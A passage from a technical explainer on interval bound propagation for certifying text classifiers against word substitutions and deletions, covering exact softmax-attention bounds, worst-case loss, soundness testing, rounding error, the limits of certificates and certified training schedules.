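summary for word i = pᵢ₁b₁ + pᵢ₂b₂ + …

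The summary consists mostly of the hypothesis words that match premise word i best. The model also computes a summary of the premise for each hypothesis word. A second network, G, processes each word together with its summary, and the model adds up the results for each sentence. A third network, H, computes the class logits from the two totals.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use a more general form. Three affine functions turn each word vector into a query q, a key k and a value v. To update word i, the layer computes a score for every word j,

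sⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + μⱼ

where d is the number of coordinates in a key and μⱼ is a fixed term, used for example to hide padding. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …. In the decomposable attention model, F(aᵢ) serves as the query, F(bⱼ) as the key, and bⱼ itself as the value.

### The interval computation in order

IBP follows the same steps as the layer:

1. Apply the affine rule to get intervals for every coordinate of the queries, keys and values.
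2. Bound each score with the dot-product rule, then divide by √d and add μⱼ.
3. Compute the exact softmax limits for each weight from the score intervals.
4. Bound the weighted sum of the values.

Suppose there are two words, and each query, key and value has one coordinate. The query lies in [1, 2], and the keys lie in [0.5, 1] and [0, 0.5]. The scores then lie in [0.5, 2] and [0, 1], so the first weight lies in [0.38, 0.88] and the second in [0.12, 0.62].

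If the attacker can change only one of two sentences, some of these intervals have zero width. Jia and colleagues let the attacker change the hypothesis but not the premise, so every premise vector F(aᵢ) is fixed and the affine rule is enough to bound the scores. When a hypothesis word attends to the premise, the values are also fixed, and only the attention weights vary. In a transformer that reads a single text, the queries, keys and values are usually all uncertain.

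### Why the last step goes wrong

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes the weighted sum as a dot product between the weights and the values. In the example with two words, suppose the values lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1]. The dot-product rule then gives an upper limit of 0.88 × 2 + 0.62 × 1 = 2.38, but the output cannot exceed 2 because it is a weighted average of the two values.

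The error grows with the size of the values. Three scores in [0, 1] put each weight in [0.155, 0.576]. If all three values are exactly 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. The dot-product rule instead gives [4.66, 17.28], because the lower limits of the weights add up to 0.47 and the upper limits add up to 1.73.

Subtracting a common number m from the values before multiplying removes this error. Since the weights add up to 1,

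p₁v₁ + … + pₙvₙ = m + p₁(v₁ − m) + … + pₙ(vₙ − m)

With m = 10, every difference is 0 and the interval is exact. If the values are 11, 10 and 9, the original form still gives [4.66, 17.28], while subtracting 10 gives [9.58, 10.42].

The upper and lower limits can use different choices of m. For the upper limit, the best m is always one of the values, and the result is the largest weighted sum possible when the weights stay within their limits and add up to 1. A program can also find this sum by starting every weight at its lower limit and giving the remaining weight to the largest values first, much as Zhang and colleagues did for the total weight of a group of words. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, uses a similar greedy method that also limits how far the weights can move in total. This method took 1.4 seconds for a million words, once the intervals were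 known.

The bound is still somewhat loose with the best m. For values 1, 0 and −1 and scores in [0, 1], the upper limit is 0.576 − 0.155 = 0.421, but the true maximum is 0.364. The limit cannot be reached because the first weight is 0.576 only when the second score is 0, while the third weight is 0.155 only when the second score is 1.

### The exact bound for a box of scores

To find the true maximum, work with the scores directly. Write yⱼ = exp(sⱼ). If the score sⱼ ranges over [lⱼ, uⱼ], then yⱼ ranges from Lⱼ = exp(lⱼ) to Uⱼ = exp(uⱼ), and the weighted sum is

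f = (v₁y₁ + … + vₙyₙ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ)

Hold every yⱼ fixed except yᵢ. Let A be the sum of the other terms in the numerator and D the sum of the other terms in the denominator. Then

f = (vᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D), with derivative (vᵢD − A) / (yᵢ + D)²

The sign of the derivative doesn't depend on yᵢ, so f rises, falls or stays constant over the whole interval. We can therefore move yᵢ to one end of the interval without making f smaller. Doing this for each score in turn shows that f reaches its maximum at a corner of the box, where every score is at one of its limits.

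A box with n scores has 2ⁿ corners, which is about 10⁶⁰ for 200 words, but sorting the values leaves only n + 1 to check. The derivative of f with respect to the score sᵢ is

∂f/∂sᵢ = pᵢ(vᵢ − f)

Raising a score therefore raises f if the word's value is above the current average and lowers f if it is below. Let M be the maximum of f. At the maximum, every word with a value above M has its score at the upper limit, because otherwise raising the score would increase f. Similarly, every word with a value below M has its score at the lower limit. Scores of words whose value equals M have no effect. If the words are sorted from the largest value to the smallest, the maximum occurs with the first m scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, for some m from 0 to n.

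When the values are uncertain, the upper bound uses the upper limit of every value and the lower bound uses the lower limit. This works because the weights are never negative, so raising a value never lowers the sum. Both bounds are still exact if the values can vary independently of the scores.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove these results in *Vertex-Softmax* and give an algorithm. For the upper bound, it works as follows:

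1. Sort the words by the upper limits of their values, largest first.
2. Subtract the largest uⱼ from all the score limits, then exponentiate them to get Lⱼ and Uⱼ. This prevents overflow and leaves the ratio f unchanged.
3. Compute running totals of Uⱼ and vⱼUⱼ from the front of the list, and of Lⱼ and vⱼLⱼ from the back.
4. For each m from 0 to n, combine the totals for the first m words with those for the remaining words, and divide numerator by denominator.
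5. Return the largest of the n + 1 ratios.

The lower bound uses the lower limits of the values, sorted from smallest to largest, and returns the smallest ratio. For the values 1, 0 and −1 with scores in [0, 1], the candidates for the upper bound are these (without the subtraction in step 2, which isn't needed for such small numbers):

| Scores at their upper limit | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
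|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| First | e − 1 = 1.718 | e + 2 = 4.718 | 0.364 |
| First and second | e − 1 = 1.718 | 2e + 1 = 6.437 | 0.267 |
| All three | 0 | 3e = 8.155 | 0 |

If each value can also move by 0.1 in either direction, the upper limits rise by 0.1, to 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9, so the upper bound also rises by 0.1, to 0.464. Multiplying the intervals directly gives a looser upper bound of 0.552.

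In a full IBP pass, each output coordinate has its own values, which need a separate sorted list. The order doesn't depend on the query, so words that attend to the same values can share each coordinate's list. The work after sorting grows with text length at the same rate as the ordinary weighted sum.

The sorting argument is older than its use in attention. *Vertex-Softmax* credits the corner property to Dinkelbach's 1967 work on ratios and presents the reduction to n + 1 candidates as new, but researchers in fuzzy logic have long used the same reduction to bound a weighted average whose weights are intervals. *A multi-objective reliability-redundancy allocation problem with active redundancy* (2020) describes Karnik and Mendel's 2001 method, which sorts the values and finds where the weights switch from one limit to the other. *Type-2 fuzzy reliability redundancy allocation problem and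 its solution* (2020) lists a faster version, which starts from an estimated switch point, computes the average, and moves the switch point to where that average falls among the sorted values. It repeats these last two steps until the switch point stops moving, so it usually doesn't need to try every candidate.

### Bounding the margin instead of each coordinate

All coordinates of an attention output share the same weights, and IBP ignores this dependence if it bounds each coordinate separately. Suppose two words have the value vectors (1, 1) and (0, 0), and both scores range over [0, 1]. Both output coordinates equal the first weight, which lies in [0.27, 0.73]. If the next layer subtracts one coordinate from the other, the result is always 0, but the affine rule gives [−0.46, 0.46].

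If an affine layer follows, a program can avoid this by applying the layer's weights to the values first. Each word then has a single number, its contribution to the quantity of interest, and the sorting algorithm bounds the weighted sum of these numbers. In the example, both contributions are 0, so the bound is exact. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi bound the classification margin this way, first replacing any further layers with a linear lower bound on the margin.

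### Tests on image classifiers

The experiments in *Vertex-Softmax* use images and synthetic data, not text. The image classifiers cut each picture into square patches, which take the place of words, and the attacker can shift every pixel by a small amount. The baseline is CROWN, a verification method that carries linear bounds through the network. The new method, Vertex-CROWN, uses CROWN to bound the scores and the sorting algorithm to bound the weighted sum. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified handwritten digits that each method proved robust, for networks with an attention layer followed by a linear classifier. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

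| Task | Patches | Pixel shift | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros and ones | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Zeros and ones | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Zeros and ones | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Zeros and ones | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The exact algorithm helps most at a shift of 0.03 on the two-digit task, where CROWN's softmax bounds are loose but the score intervals are still narrow enough to be useful. It helps less with all ten digits, where most images remain unproved.

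The gains are also smaller when further nonlinear layers follow the attention layer. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested such networks on pictures of clothing, taking the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each competing class. At a shift of 0.02, certified accuracy rose from 5.6% to 14.0%. The networks classified 70.8% of the unaltered pictures correctly. On a similar network for digits, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. They estimated that the sorting algorithm took only 0.0002 seconds and that nearly all the extra time went into bounding the scores, the values and the later layers.

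A test on randomly generated attention problems is closer to plain IBP, because its score intervals came from the four-corner rule. With four words, the exact algorithm proved 18.0% of cases, and the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues proved 12.8%. With 32 words or more, neither method proved anything. At 128 words, the exact algorithm reduced the average gap between the proved margin and the worst margin an attack found from 0.677 to 0.543, so four fifths of the gap remained even when softmax was treated exactly.

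### What the intervals leave out

No method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals and the values alone, because a sound bound has to hold for every point in the box of scores, including the corner where the sorting algorithm finds the maximum.

The score intervals leave out some information, including how the scores depend on one another. In the earlier example of three equal scores that move together over [0, 1], the values 1, 0 and −1 always give an output of 0. The sorting algorithm still returns [−0.364, 0.364], because it receives the same three intervals as before.

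The intervals also don't record which score goes with which value. Suppose the first of two words is fixed, with score 0 and value 0. The second has two possible substitutes, one with score −1 and value 2, the other with score 1 and value 0. The first substitute gives an output of 0.27 × 2 = 0.54 and the second gives 0. IBP stores the intervals [−1, 1] for the score and [0, 2] for the value. Although no substitute has both the highest score and the highest value, IBP combines them to get an upper bound of 0.73 × 2 = 1.46.

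Ignoring the link between scores and values can loosen the bound more than ignoring the links among the scores. In a small test by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, with one query and a dense grid of inputs for comparison, the lower bound was 0.205 below the true minimum. Replacing the values with their lower limits caused 0.157 of this gap, and treating the scores as independent caused the remaining 0.048.

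Ataei shows that shrinking the perturbation doesn't solve the problem. When a word's score rises as its value falls, the bound can overestimate the maximum by a fixed share of the output's true range, however small the perturbation. Ataei proposes an alternative that tracks the products of attention weights and changes in the word vectors, and bounds the output by optimising over a large matrix of these products. Its error shrinks with the square of the perturbation, so halving the perturbation divides the error by about four.

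On the attention heads of GPT-2, this method's bounds were typically four to twenty times tighter than CROWN's. But when the query was uncertain, computing a bound for one head took a median of 22 seconds with five tokens and 382 seconds with thirteen. The perturbations were small changes to each head's input vectors, not word substitutions.

### Exact bounds for a list of substitutes

Word substitutions have a structure that makes one attention head easier to bound exactly. Ataei starts from the question of whether the output can exceed some number λ. Multiplying the weighted average by its positive denominator shows that the output exceeds λ exactly when

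exp(s₁)(v₁ − λ) + … + exp(sₙ)(vₙ − λ) > 0

When the query word is fixed, each term depends on only one word, so the attacker's best choice at each position is the substitute that maximizes that position's term. If the sum of these largest terms is negative, no combination of substitutes gives an output above λ. A search over λ then finds the exact maximum. If the query word also has substitutes, the program repeats the search for each of them and keeps the largest result.

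In the example with two substitutes, setting λ = 1 makes the fixed word contribute 1 × (0 − 1) = −1. The substitutes contribute exp(−1) × (2 − 1) = 0.37 and exp(1) × (0 − 1) = −2.72, so the largest possible total is −0.63 and the output cannot exceed 1. Lowering λ until the largest total reaches zero gives the true maximum, 0.54. This is tighter than the earlier bound of 1.46 because the method keeps each word's score paired with its own value.

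For a text of 200 words with nine options each, bounding one output of one word requires computing about 16,000 scores, although the text has 9²⁰⁰ variants. However, the method works only where each word's vector depends on that word alone, as in the first layer of a transformer. After that layer, every vector depends on the whole text, so each position no longer has a short list of possible vectors.

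If the vectors range over boxes and the query is uncertain, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard. Ataei proves this even for two words with fixed values. The difficulty comes from the attention score rather than softmax, because finding the score's range is already NP-hard when both word vectors are uncertain.

### Deleting words

An attacker can also delete words, which removes scores from the softmax instead of changing them. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, used IBP to study deletions in the decomposable attention model because they were concerned about models ignoring too much of their input. In the example about the boy with the toy, deleting words from the premise raised the model's confidence from 86.4% to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, a search could delete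 at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence.

They tried to prove that no deletion of premise words makes the model more confident in its original prediction. The number of possible deletions doubles with each additional word, so checking them all is feasible only for short sentences.

Consider first the deletion of a single premise word, r. The network F processes each word separately, so the scores of the remaining words stay the same. When a hypothesis word attends to the premise, the softmax denominator loses one term, and each remaining weight grows accordingly:

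new pᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵣ)

For example, if the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third word changes the other two to 0.625 and 0.375. The program can therefore compute the new summary exactly for each r. It then takes the smallest and largest value of each coordinate over all choices of r, which gives a box that covers every single-word deletion. Finally, it propagates this box through the networks G and H using ordinary interval rules.

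With several deletions, there are too many combinations to compute one by one. But the renormalised weights still add to 1, so each summary is a weighted average of the remaining word vectors. Each of its coordinates therefore lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the original word vectors. Welbl and colleagues use these limits, which don't depend on the attention weights.

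The deletions also remove terms from the total over the premise words. Let gᵢ be the output of G for premise word i. It doesn't change when other premise words disappear, because it depends only on word i and the hypothesis. G ends with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU whose outputs are always positive, so each deletion lowers the total. If at least one word goes and at least one stays, each coordinate of the total lies between

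smallest gᵢ and original total − smallest gᵢ

These limits can be very wide. If ten words each contribute 1 to some coordinate, its interval is [1, 9].

The limits on each coordinate of a summary are exact, because the attacker can delete every word except the one with the largest or smallest value in that coordinate. The box is loose because it combines coordinate values that need different words to survive. It also allows a summary that only a single surviving word could produce to occur with a total that requires nearly all the words.

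Welbl and colleagues trained the model in several ways, one of which penalized it when the IBP upper bound on the confidence exceeded the original confidence. The table shows percentages on the SNLI test set. An example counts as verified if the prediction is correct and IBP proves that no deletion raises the confidence. The last column counts correct predictions for which a search found no such deletion, so it is an upper limit, like attack accuracy.

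| Training | Accuracy | Verified | No violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Random deletions added to the data | 76.4 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| Adversarial, with search | 76.1 | 5.5 | 23.8 |
| IBP | 75.5 | 18.4 | 19.3 |

IBP training raised the verified share from 2.8% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. With standard training, the search found a violation for nearly every correctly classified example, so loose bounds aren't the main reason for the low verified share. On a second collection, MultiNLI, IBP training raised the verified share from 7.8% to 17.4% but reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%.

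Adversarial training may still produce a model that has the property more often than IBP training does. Welbl and colleagues could check every deletion for premises of up to 12 tokens. The adversarially trained model had the property on 31.9% of these examples and the IBP-trained model on 20.7%. But IBP could prove the property on only 5.1% of them for the adversarially trained model, against 19.3% for the IBP-trained one.

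The property is debatable because deleting a qualifier such as "somewhat" could reasonably make a model more confident. Welbl and colleagues acknowledge this but found such words to be very rare in the data. A proof of the property also doesn't cover substitutions, for which the same architecture reached 72.4% certified accuracy on SNLI after Jia and colleagues trained it with IBP.

Extending the method to transformers would require further changes. The decomposable attention model ignores word order, so deleting a word leaves the other words' vectors unchanged. Transformers usually add position information to each word's vector, so a deletion changes the vector of every later word. Welbl and colleagues name two other obstacles for BERT, a widely used transformer: its depth loosens interval bounds, and it splits words into several tokens.

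## From output intervals to a worst-case loss and a certificate

An IBP pass produces an interval for each class's logit. The attacker wants to lower the correct class's logit and raise the others, so the worst combination is the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class.

### The worst-case logits

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. Number the classes so that class 1 is correct, and let z₁, z₂, … be the logits. The difference form of softmax then gives

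loss = log(1 + sum of exp(zⱼ − z₁) over j ≥ 2)

Suppose IBP puts each zⱼ in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. For every permitted text, zⱼ is at most uⱼ and z₁ is at least l₁, so zⱼ − z₁ is at most uⱼ − l₁. The exponential and the logarithm are increasing functions, so replacing each difference with this limit can only raise the loss. Hence

loss ≤ log(1 + sum of exp(uⱼ − l₁) over j ≥ 2)

The right-hand side is the ordinary cross-entropy for one set of logits, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Gowal and colleagues call these the worst-case logits. A program can pass them to its existing loss function. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the same formula when the uncertainty lies in the network's weights instead of its input.

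For example, let the correct class's logit lie in [1.0, 2.5] and the only other class's logit in [−0.5, 0.8]. The margin is at least 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the classifier labels every permitted text correctly. The loss is at most log(1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.598.

With two classes, a positive margin is equivalent to a loss below log 2, or 0.693. With more classes, a certificate can hold even if the loss bound is higher. With three classes and both margins at least 0.1, the loss bound is log(1 + 2exp(−0.1)) = 1.03, but every prediction is correct. The loss bound is also calculated as if all the competing logits reached their upper limits on the same text, while certification only requires comparing the correct class with one competitor at a time. A program should therefore use the margins to decide whether a text is certified, and the loss for training. Gowal and colleagues also tried training losses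 that penalise each margin separately, but worst-case cross-entropy gave higher verified accuracy on all their datasets.

### Merging the last layer with the margin

The logits usually come from a linear layer, so they share inputs, and bounding them separately brings back the dependency problem. Suppose the correct class's logit is 3h + 1 and the other class's logit is 2h, with h in [0, 1]. The separate intervals are [1, 4] and [0, 2], which give a lower bound of 1 − 2 = −1 on the margin. But the margin equals (3h + 1) − 2h = h + 1, so it is at least 1. The bound on the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31.

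In general, the margin between two classes is itself an affine function of the last hidden layer. Its weights are the differences between the two classes' weights, and its bias is the difference between their biases. A program can therefore skip the logits and apply the affine rule directly to each margin. If hidden unit i has radius rᵢ and the two classes give it weights aᵢ and bᵢ, then

- separate bounds give the margin a radius of (|a₁| + |b₁|)r₁ + (|a₂| + |b₂|)r₂ + …
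- the merged bound gives it a radius of |a₁ − b₁|r₁ + |a₂ − b₂|r₂ + …

The merged radius is never larger than the unmerged one, and the two are equal if aᵢ and bᵢ never have the same sign. Merging helps most when an uncertain unit has large weights of the same sign for both classes. To bound the cross-entropy, the program sets the correct class's logit to 0 and every other logit to the upper bound on that logit minus the correct one.

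Gowal and colleagues found that merging improved results slightly but consistently, especially for networks with limited capacity. The gain may be small because training can also reduce the looseness by producing last-layer weights with opposite signs. Merging makes no difference for a classifier with a single output, such as the IMDB models of Jia and colleagues, because that output is already the margin, up to its sign.

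### What a failed certificate means

Certification can fail because the classifier is fragile or only because the bound is loose, and a search for harmful changes can sometimes show which. If the search finds a permitted text that the classifier gets wrong, even a tighter bound could not have produced a certificate. If it finds nothing, either explanation is still possible.

The two tests therefore sort the test set into certified texts, texts with a known error, and unresolved texts. The share of unresolved texts is the gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy. For a convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained on IMDB with data augmentation, this gap was 35 percentage points. Certification can also be much faster than an attack. On 1,000 reviews, computing certificates for the IBP-trained network took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

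A proof and an attack can also bracket the size of a permitted change. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) switched off part of the attention in a small transformer so that it would lose one skill and keep another. They then used CROWN to prove that this remained true when the word vectors moved slightly. The proof that the first skill was gone held for movements up to 0.0091, and an attack first succeeded at 0.03. The claim that the other skill remained had two parts, with proofs that held up to 0.0079 and 0.0098 and attacks that succeeded at 0.05 and 0.1, respectively.

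Uddin and colleagues use the width of these gaps to measure how loose their bounds are. The width is only an upper limit on the looseness, because the attack may have missed harmful movements closer to the certified limit. On a small ReLU network, CROWN's limits matched those of an exact solver. This suggests that the program works correctly, but as they point out, it doesn't show that the bounds are equally tight for softmax.

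A complete solver can resolve some of the remaining cases. Gowal and colleagues ran one on networks they had trained with IBP to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At a pixel shift of 2/255, IBP alone left 55.88% of test images unproved or misclassified, and the solver reduced this to 49.98%. So about 6% of the images had failed only because the IBP bounds were loose. At a shift of 8/255, the solver proved only about 0.5% more of the images.

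Attack results can also show that loose bounds aren't the only reason for a low certified rate. In the randomly generated attention problems from *Vertex-Softmax*, the average proved margin fell from −0.202 with four words to −0.532 with 128, while the average margin that an attack reached fell from 0.254 to 0.011. The true worst margin can't be higher than the one an attack reaches, so at 128 words even exact bounds would have proved an average margin of at most 0.011.

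### Testing the code for soundness

Wrongly narrow intervals certify more texts, so a bug in a bound can look like an improvement. Before tightening the bounds, it is worth checking that the intervals contain every value the allowed perturbations can produce.

The simplest check uses input intervals of zero width. Apart from rounding, every interval in the network should then contain only the value from an ordinary forward pass. A second check runs random texts from the substitution sets through the network and tests whether every node's value lies within its interval. If some values fall outside, the search for the bug should start at the earliest layer where this happens. This check would quickly expose an error such as the unsound shortcut for matrix products. The tests should include texts with padding and words without substitutes, where softmax code tends to fail.

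Random texts seldom reach the extremes of a node's range, so it helps to also sample texts found by an attack. On short inputs, a program can try every variant and find the exact range of every node. A six-word sentence with four options per word has 4,096 variants. Huang and colleagues ran this kind of exhaustive search on short film-review sentences. Individual rules can be tested in the same way. *Vertex-Softmax* compared its sorting algorithm with a search over all corners for up to 16 scores, which have 65,536 corners.

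Passing such tests doesn't prove that the code is sound for longer inputs. Uddin and colleagues show how much sampling can miss. They constructed a network that appeared to have lost a skill at all 40,401 points of a grid, but an exact solver found that the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points. Three of 160 networks with four or five inputs had the same problem after ordinary training. They also prove that no deterministic procedure can rule out such failures over a continuous region by querying the network at finitely many points. A substitution set is finite, so enumeration does settle the question when the text is short enough.

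### Finding the layer where the bounds become loose

Once the code passes these tests, the same sampled texts can help locate the looseness:

1. Run IBP and record the width of every interval, layer by layer.
2. Run the sampled texts through the network and record the smallest and largest value at every node.
3. Divide each interval's width by the width of the sampled range.
4. Replace one layer's intervals with its sampled ranges, continue IBP from there, and note the margin's lower limit. Repeat this for each layer.

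Interval widths alone can mislead, because the true range may also be wide and layers differ in scale. The ratio in step 3 corrects for both. It can overstate the looseness, because samples may miss part of the true range, but a sudden rise from one layer to the next still suggests where the bounds become loose.

As an example, a small network takes an input x in [0, 1] and computes a = x and b = 1 − x. It multiplies them to get p = ab, then computes u = 2p and v = 3p. The margin is 0.5 + u − v. The last column of the table gives the lower bound on the margin after replacing each row's intervals with the sampled ranges, assuming the samples include the extremes.

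| Quantity | IBP interval | Sampled range | Ratio of widths | Margin's lower limit after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | [0, 1] each | [0, 1] each | 1 | −2.5 |
| p | [0, 1] | [0, 0.25] | 4 | −0.25 |
| u | [0, 2] | [0, 0.5] | 4 | −0.25 |
| v | [0, 3] | [0, 0.75] | 4 | −0.25 |
| Margin | [−2.5, 2.5] | [0.25, 0.5] | 20 | 0.25 |

(The program replaces u and v together, since they belong to the same layer.)

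The true margin is at least 0.25, but IBP gives a lower bound of −2.5. Replacing the interval for p raises that bound by 2.25, to −0.25, so most of the looseness comes from the product, where a and b depend on the same x. The remaining 0.5 comes from the final subtraction, where u and v depend on the same p. A better rule for the product alone would therefore not certify this input.

Step 4 assigns looseness to the layer where it starts, even if later layers amplify it. Here, the interval for p extends 0.75 too far, and the weight of 3 in v increases this to 2.25. The replacement must also cover everything that later layers use. In an LSTM, that means both the cell state and the hidden state. In a transformer, it includes the values that residual connections carry past a layer unchanged.

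These results are diagnostic and not sound, because a sampled range may exclude values that some permitted text produces. A positive margin after a replacement shows only that a tighter sound bound at that layer might be enough to produce a certificate.

Gowal and colleagues made a similar comparison for a network with two inputs, plotting densely sampled outputs and the interval box around them at several stages of IBP training. The box was very loose at first and tightened as training progressed.

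### Rounding errors

The proofs behind IBP assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round the result of nearly every operation. Single precision keeps about seven significant digits and double precision about 16. Because of rounding, the computed lower limit of a margin may be slightly higher than the true one, and the deployed network doesn't compute exactly the function that the proof describes.

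The order of additions also affects the result. In single precision, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves 100,000,000, so adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add the same terms in different orders can therefore produce different logits from the same weights and text.

Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that holds with no margin. An exact solver proved it using fractions, but the program that ran the network in double precision violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region. Their remedy is to prove that the output is above its threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error, so that the claim also holds for the program. They estimated this error at about 10⁻¹³ for their small networks and required margins of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶ in the exact solver's proofs.

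An IBP certificate needs a similar allowance for rounding error in the bound, unless the program rounds its limits outwards. The 0.2 margin in the earlier example is large enough to cover this error in most networks, but a margin of 0.0000001 in single precision is not. Many published results make no such allowance. *Vertex-Softmax*, for example, states that its soundness proofs hold in real arithmetic and that its main tables were computed in ordinary floating point.

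### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that the predictions are correct only if the original label is right for every text in the permitted set. If a substitution reverses the meaning of a review, the certificate proves that the classifier gets the altered review wrong. For the assumption that labels are preserved, Jia and colleagues rely on earlier work in which people judged that altered texts kept their labels. Those judgements covered examples found by an attack, not every combination of substitutes.

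Edits outside the permitted set can still change the prediction, and a set defined by small movements of word vectors may contain no text except the original. In the transformer that Uddin and colleagues tested, replacing one token moved its vector by at least 2.94, about 324 times the movement their proof covered.

Certified accuracy also describes only the texts in the test set. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, to extend test results to new data. If 1,000 test texts are an independent random sample of the texts a classifier will receive, then with 95% confidence its certified accuracy on those future texts is no more than 3.9 percentage points below the measured value. This guarantee no longer applies if the kind of text changes.

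### Do certificates make a system secure?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". They point out that a certificate gives a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not the current prediction is right, although researchers often describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An altered text that fools the classifier can therefore have a certificate too, and an operator who receives a text doesn't know its true label or whether someone has already altered it.

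Their extreme example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, so it is certified on every input but useless. They add that certificates can help an attacker by revealing where harmful changes cannot exist, and recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Defenders of certificates can answer part of this. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so the constant classifier would score 50% on two equally common classes. A certificate for a received text is also informative if the attacker's limits are known. If the certified set around the received text contains the original, the classifier gives both texts the same label, so the attack didn't cause any error in that label. Cullen and colleagues accept that predictions stay constant under attacks within the certified limits, but stress that this doesn't make them correct.

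This defence needs care with word substitutions because the sets need not be symmetric. One word can be among the eight nearest neighbours of another but not vice versa, so the set around an altered text may not contain the original. An operator could instead build the box at each position from every word that the attacker could have changed into the received one. A certificate for these reversed sets would cover every possible original text.

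Cullen and colleagues also consider the objection that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but expect that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. They also respond to the objection that certificates are still research tools for specialists, arguing that other people may overestimate what a certificate covers unless its limits are explained clearly. They support these concerns with a comparison to differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising, rather than with data on how users of certified models behave. Their argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of how researchers present certificates than as evidence that certificates make systems less secure.

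## Training a model so that its bounds are tight

IBP proves almost nothing about a network trained only for accuracy. When Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM on IMDB in the ordinary way, IBP could certify none of 1,000 test reviews. They therefore included the bound in the training loss to favor weights that give both correct predictions and narrow intervals.

### The training objective

For each training text, Jia and colleagues minimise

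(1 − κ) × loss + κ × loss bound

The loss is the cross-entropy on the original text, and the loss bound is the IBP upper limit on the worst-case loss. The weight κ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1, which trains on the bound alone. Jia and colleagues used final values of 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI.

The interval rules consist of additions, products, minima, maxima and smooth functions, so standard software can compute the gradient of the loss bound with respect to every weight. Training on this bound does not require searching for harmful variants of the input.

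A single weight is enough to show what this gradient does. Suppose the margin is wx, where x has centre c and radius r. The margin's lower limit is

wc − |w|r

The second term penalises each weight's size in proportion to the radius of its input. It therefore mostly shrinks the weights on inputs that the attacker can change a lot, whereas a standard weight penalty shrinks all weights alike. If the interval for x contains zero, any nonzero weight makes the lower limit negative, so minimising the loss bound alone would set w to 0.

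The ordinary loss can work against tighter bounds. Let x be 0.5 for the original text, with the interval [−0.2, 0.6]. A positive w gives the original text a margin of 0.5w, but the worst-case margin is −0.2w. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). As w rises from 0, the ordinary term lowers the objective at a rate of 0.25(1 − κ), and the worst-case term raises it at a rate of 0.1κ. Training therefore keeps this input if κ is below about 0.71 and discards it if κ is higher. Discarding it tightens the bound, but the network loses some evidence that is useful on unaltered texts.

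In a deeper network, the width of each interval depends on the weights of all the earlier layers, so the gradient reaches those weights too. For example, it can lower a forget gate's upper limit, which reduces the uncertainty that the LSTM's cell carries forward. At the learned word layer, in each coordinate, one substitute word sets the lower limit and another sets the upper limit. The gradient acts on these two words and tends to move them closer together in that coordinate until another word sets one of the limits.

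### Growing the box during training

Following Gowal and colleagues, Jia and colleagues start with small input intervals and widen them gradually. If a coordinate has the value x for the original word and the interval [l, u] for the substitution set, training uses

[x − ε(x − l), x + ε(u − x)]

where ε rises linearly from 0 to 1. With x = 0.3 and the interval [−0.1, 0.8], setting ε to 0.25 gives [0.2, 0.425]. Such a box leaves out the most distant substitutes, so its bounds don't certify anything about the real attacker. They only guide the training.

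The weight κ rises from 0 to its final value over the same period. On IMDB, this period lasted 40 epochs for the simpler networks and 20 for the LSTM. Training then continued at full settings, and Jia and colleagues used certified accuracy on development data to decide when to stop.

They also tested training without the gradual increases. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on 1,000 IMDB development reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors and ignores word order.

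| Schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both increase | 68.8 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| ε fixed at 1, κ increases | 46.6 | 67.6 | 43.7 |
| ε increases, κ fixed | 69.8 | 74.5 | 63.0 |
| Both fixed | 66.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |

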